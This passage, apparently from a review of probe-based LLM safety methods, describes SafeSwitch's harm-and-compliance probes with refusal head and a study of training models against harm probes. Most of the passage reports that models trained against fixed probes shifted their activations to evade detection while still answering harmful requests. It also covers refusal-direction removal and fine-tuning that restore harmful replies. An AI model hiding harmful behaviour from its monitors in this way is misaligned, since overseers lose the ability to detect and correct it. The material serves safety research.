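The paper gives Llama's original average as 38.1, but its seven individual results average 44.6. The counter-push does not improve jailbreak resistance and mainly protects harmless requests, most clearly on Llama and Qwen. The researchers tuned the fitted lines on a small set of jailbreak prompts, separate from the test prompts, so the method's jailbreak resistance did not come from training on plain requests alone. They tested no model larger than 14 billion parameters.

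### SafeSwitch: predicting a harmful answer

A harmful reply needs both a harmful request and a model that is going to answer it. Han, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Activation as the Polar Star for Steering Unsafe LLM Behavior*, built a system called SafeSwitch around that observation. It trains one probe to estimate whether the request is harmful and another to estimate whether the model will comply, then multiplies the results:

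$$p_{\text{unsafe}} = p_{\text{harmful}} \times p_{\text{comply}}$$

SafeSwitch multiplies the probability that a request is harmful by the probability that the model will comply. If the product is above 0.5, SafeSwitch adds trained weights, called a refusal head, to the step that turns the last activation into word scores. These weights make the model refuse and explain why. For example, if a request has a 0.9 probability of being harmful and the model has a 0.1 probability of complying, the product is 0.09 and SafeSwitch does not change the model. If the probability of complying is 0.8, the product is 0.72 and SafeSwitch adds the refusal head.

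Letting the model write a few tokens first made the compliance probe more accurate but the harm probe much less accurate. Han and colleagues attribute this to the difference between the tasks, since a request's harmfulness depends only on the request, while the start of a reply shows whether the model is going to comply. The final system combines a harm reading taken before the reply with a compliance reading taken after three tokens. On Llama-3.1-8B, a single probe trained to predict harmful replies directly did at least 4 points worse than the pair.

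| Model | Harmful SORRY-Bench requests answered: original | Refusal head always on | SafeSwitch | Harmless requests answered: original | Refusal head always on | SafeSwitch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 58.1% | 2.3% | 6.6% | 73.5% | 36.5% | 62.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.6% | 2.8% | 11.1% | 70.5% | 40.5% | 61.5% |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 71.8% | 2.0% | 9.0% | 74.0% | 30.0% | 54.0% |
| Ministral-8B | 80.9% | 0.8% | 7.6% | 79.0% | 2.0% | 55.5% |

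Switching the refusal head on only when needed avoids most of its side effects, but all four models still answered 9 to 24 percentage points fewer harmless requests than before. The safety gains also shrink on unfamiliar requests. Han and colleagues trained the refusal head on refusals to requests from SORRY-Bench and TrustLLM, and tested safety on the same two collections. When they trained it only on TrustLLM, Llama answered 29.6% of the SORRY-Bench requests instead of 6.6%.

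The harm probe has the same weaknesses as other harm monitors. It missed harmful requests on less common topics, such as environmental crime, and harmful requests placed among safe ones. It also wrongly flagged questions about historical events and crime films.

### Whether training on a signal spoils it as a monitor

If developers train a model to lower a probe's harm reading, the model may learn to behave better, or it may only learn to produce activations that the probe doesn't flag. In the second case, the probe no longer works as a monitor and the model is no safer. Mowshowitz (2025) called training on interpretability signals "the most forbidden technique" for this reason, while Nanda (2026) argued that the technique deserves research.

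*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) tests the worry directly. The researchers began with two models that answer harmful requests: Mistral 7B, which had little safety training, and a Llama 3 8B with its refusal direction removed. Their probes read the tokens of the model's own reply, where $z$ is above 0 for text that a probe classes as harmful. Training minimises

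$$L = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t \in T}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\max\left(0,\, 1 + z_k(h_t)\right) + \beta L_{\text{KL}}$$

over the reply's tokens $T$ and $K$ probes, with a KL term that, as in HARC, limits drift on ordinary requests. A token with a score of 0.5 adds 1.5 to the loss, and one at −1 or below adds nothing. This differs from HARC in one important respect. HARC raises the harm reading on harmful requests, whereas this loss lowers the harm reading on replies, so only the second rewards hiding harm.

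The models evaded probes that stayed fixed. The loss fell to zero, but the models kept giving harmful answers. Activations for harmful and harmless text had shifted together across the probe's boundary, so the probe classed both as harmless even though they were still distinct. When the researchers kept updating the probes on the model's current activations, the probes rotated by up to about 90 degrees and harmful replies fell. HARC guards against the same kind of drift by repeatedly recomputing its directions.

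The scores below run from 0 to 1 and measure how far replies fulfil 40 harmful requests. The "16 probes" version uses 16 non-linear probes instead of one linear probe.

| Model | Before training | One fixed probe | One updated probe | 16 updated probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Llama 3 8B, refusal removed | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.22 | 0.05 |

Linear probes fitted from scratch after training had AUROCs of 0.85 to 0.90 for harmfulness, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 for the two models before training. An old probe can therefore stop working even though a new one works nearly as well as the old one did, so an operator who trains on a signal should expect to rebuild the monitor afterwards.

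The evidence that monitoring still works after training is narrow. The main test used harmful and harmless replies from an existing dataset, which the trained model didn't write. A model that still understands text should represent those two kinds of reply differently, whatever it has learned to do with its own replies. In one example, a model asked about making a bomb wrote a dessert recipe, and a new probe gave its highest scores to the word "bomb", so the probe may partly detect alarming vocabulary. A harder test would check whether a new probe catches the harmful replies that the trained model still writes.

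After this training, explicit refusals made up at most 1% of the models' replies to harmful requests. The models instead gave harmless answers to a different reading of the request, produced instructions that didn't work, or wrote disrupted text such as endlessly repeated phrases. Disrupted text was especially common in Mistral. Removing the refusal direction changed these models' scores by only −0.03 to +0.07, because their safety doesn't rely on that direction. The same removal raised the score of the ordinary safety-trained Llama 3 from 0.09 to 0.76.

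Fine-tuning undid the safe behaviour much more easily in the Llama model trained with 16 updated probes than in the ordinary Llama 3. Fine-tuning on 400 harmless conversations raised the probe-trained model's score from 0.09 to 0.83, while the ordinary Llama 3 stayed at about 0.12. The researchers suggest that further training overrides the small set of added weights that holds the safe behaviour.

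No one has tested whether HARC makes the harmfulness signal less useful as a monitor. Its loss rewards a high reading on harmful requests, which could make Latent Guard more accurate. But HARC also brings the harmfulness and refusal directions closer together in the late layers, so anything that suppresses one may suppress the other. When Llorente-Saguer edited the refusal direction out of ordinary models, the harmfulness signal survived. Chua and colleagues don't report whether it would survive the same edit in a HARC model, or whether it remains after the 160 examples that bring harmful replies back.
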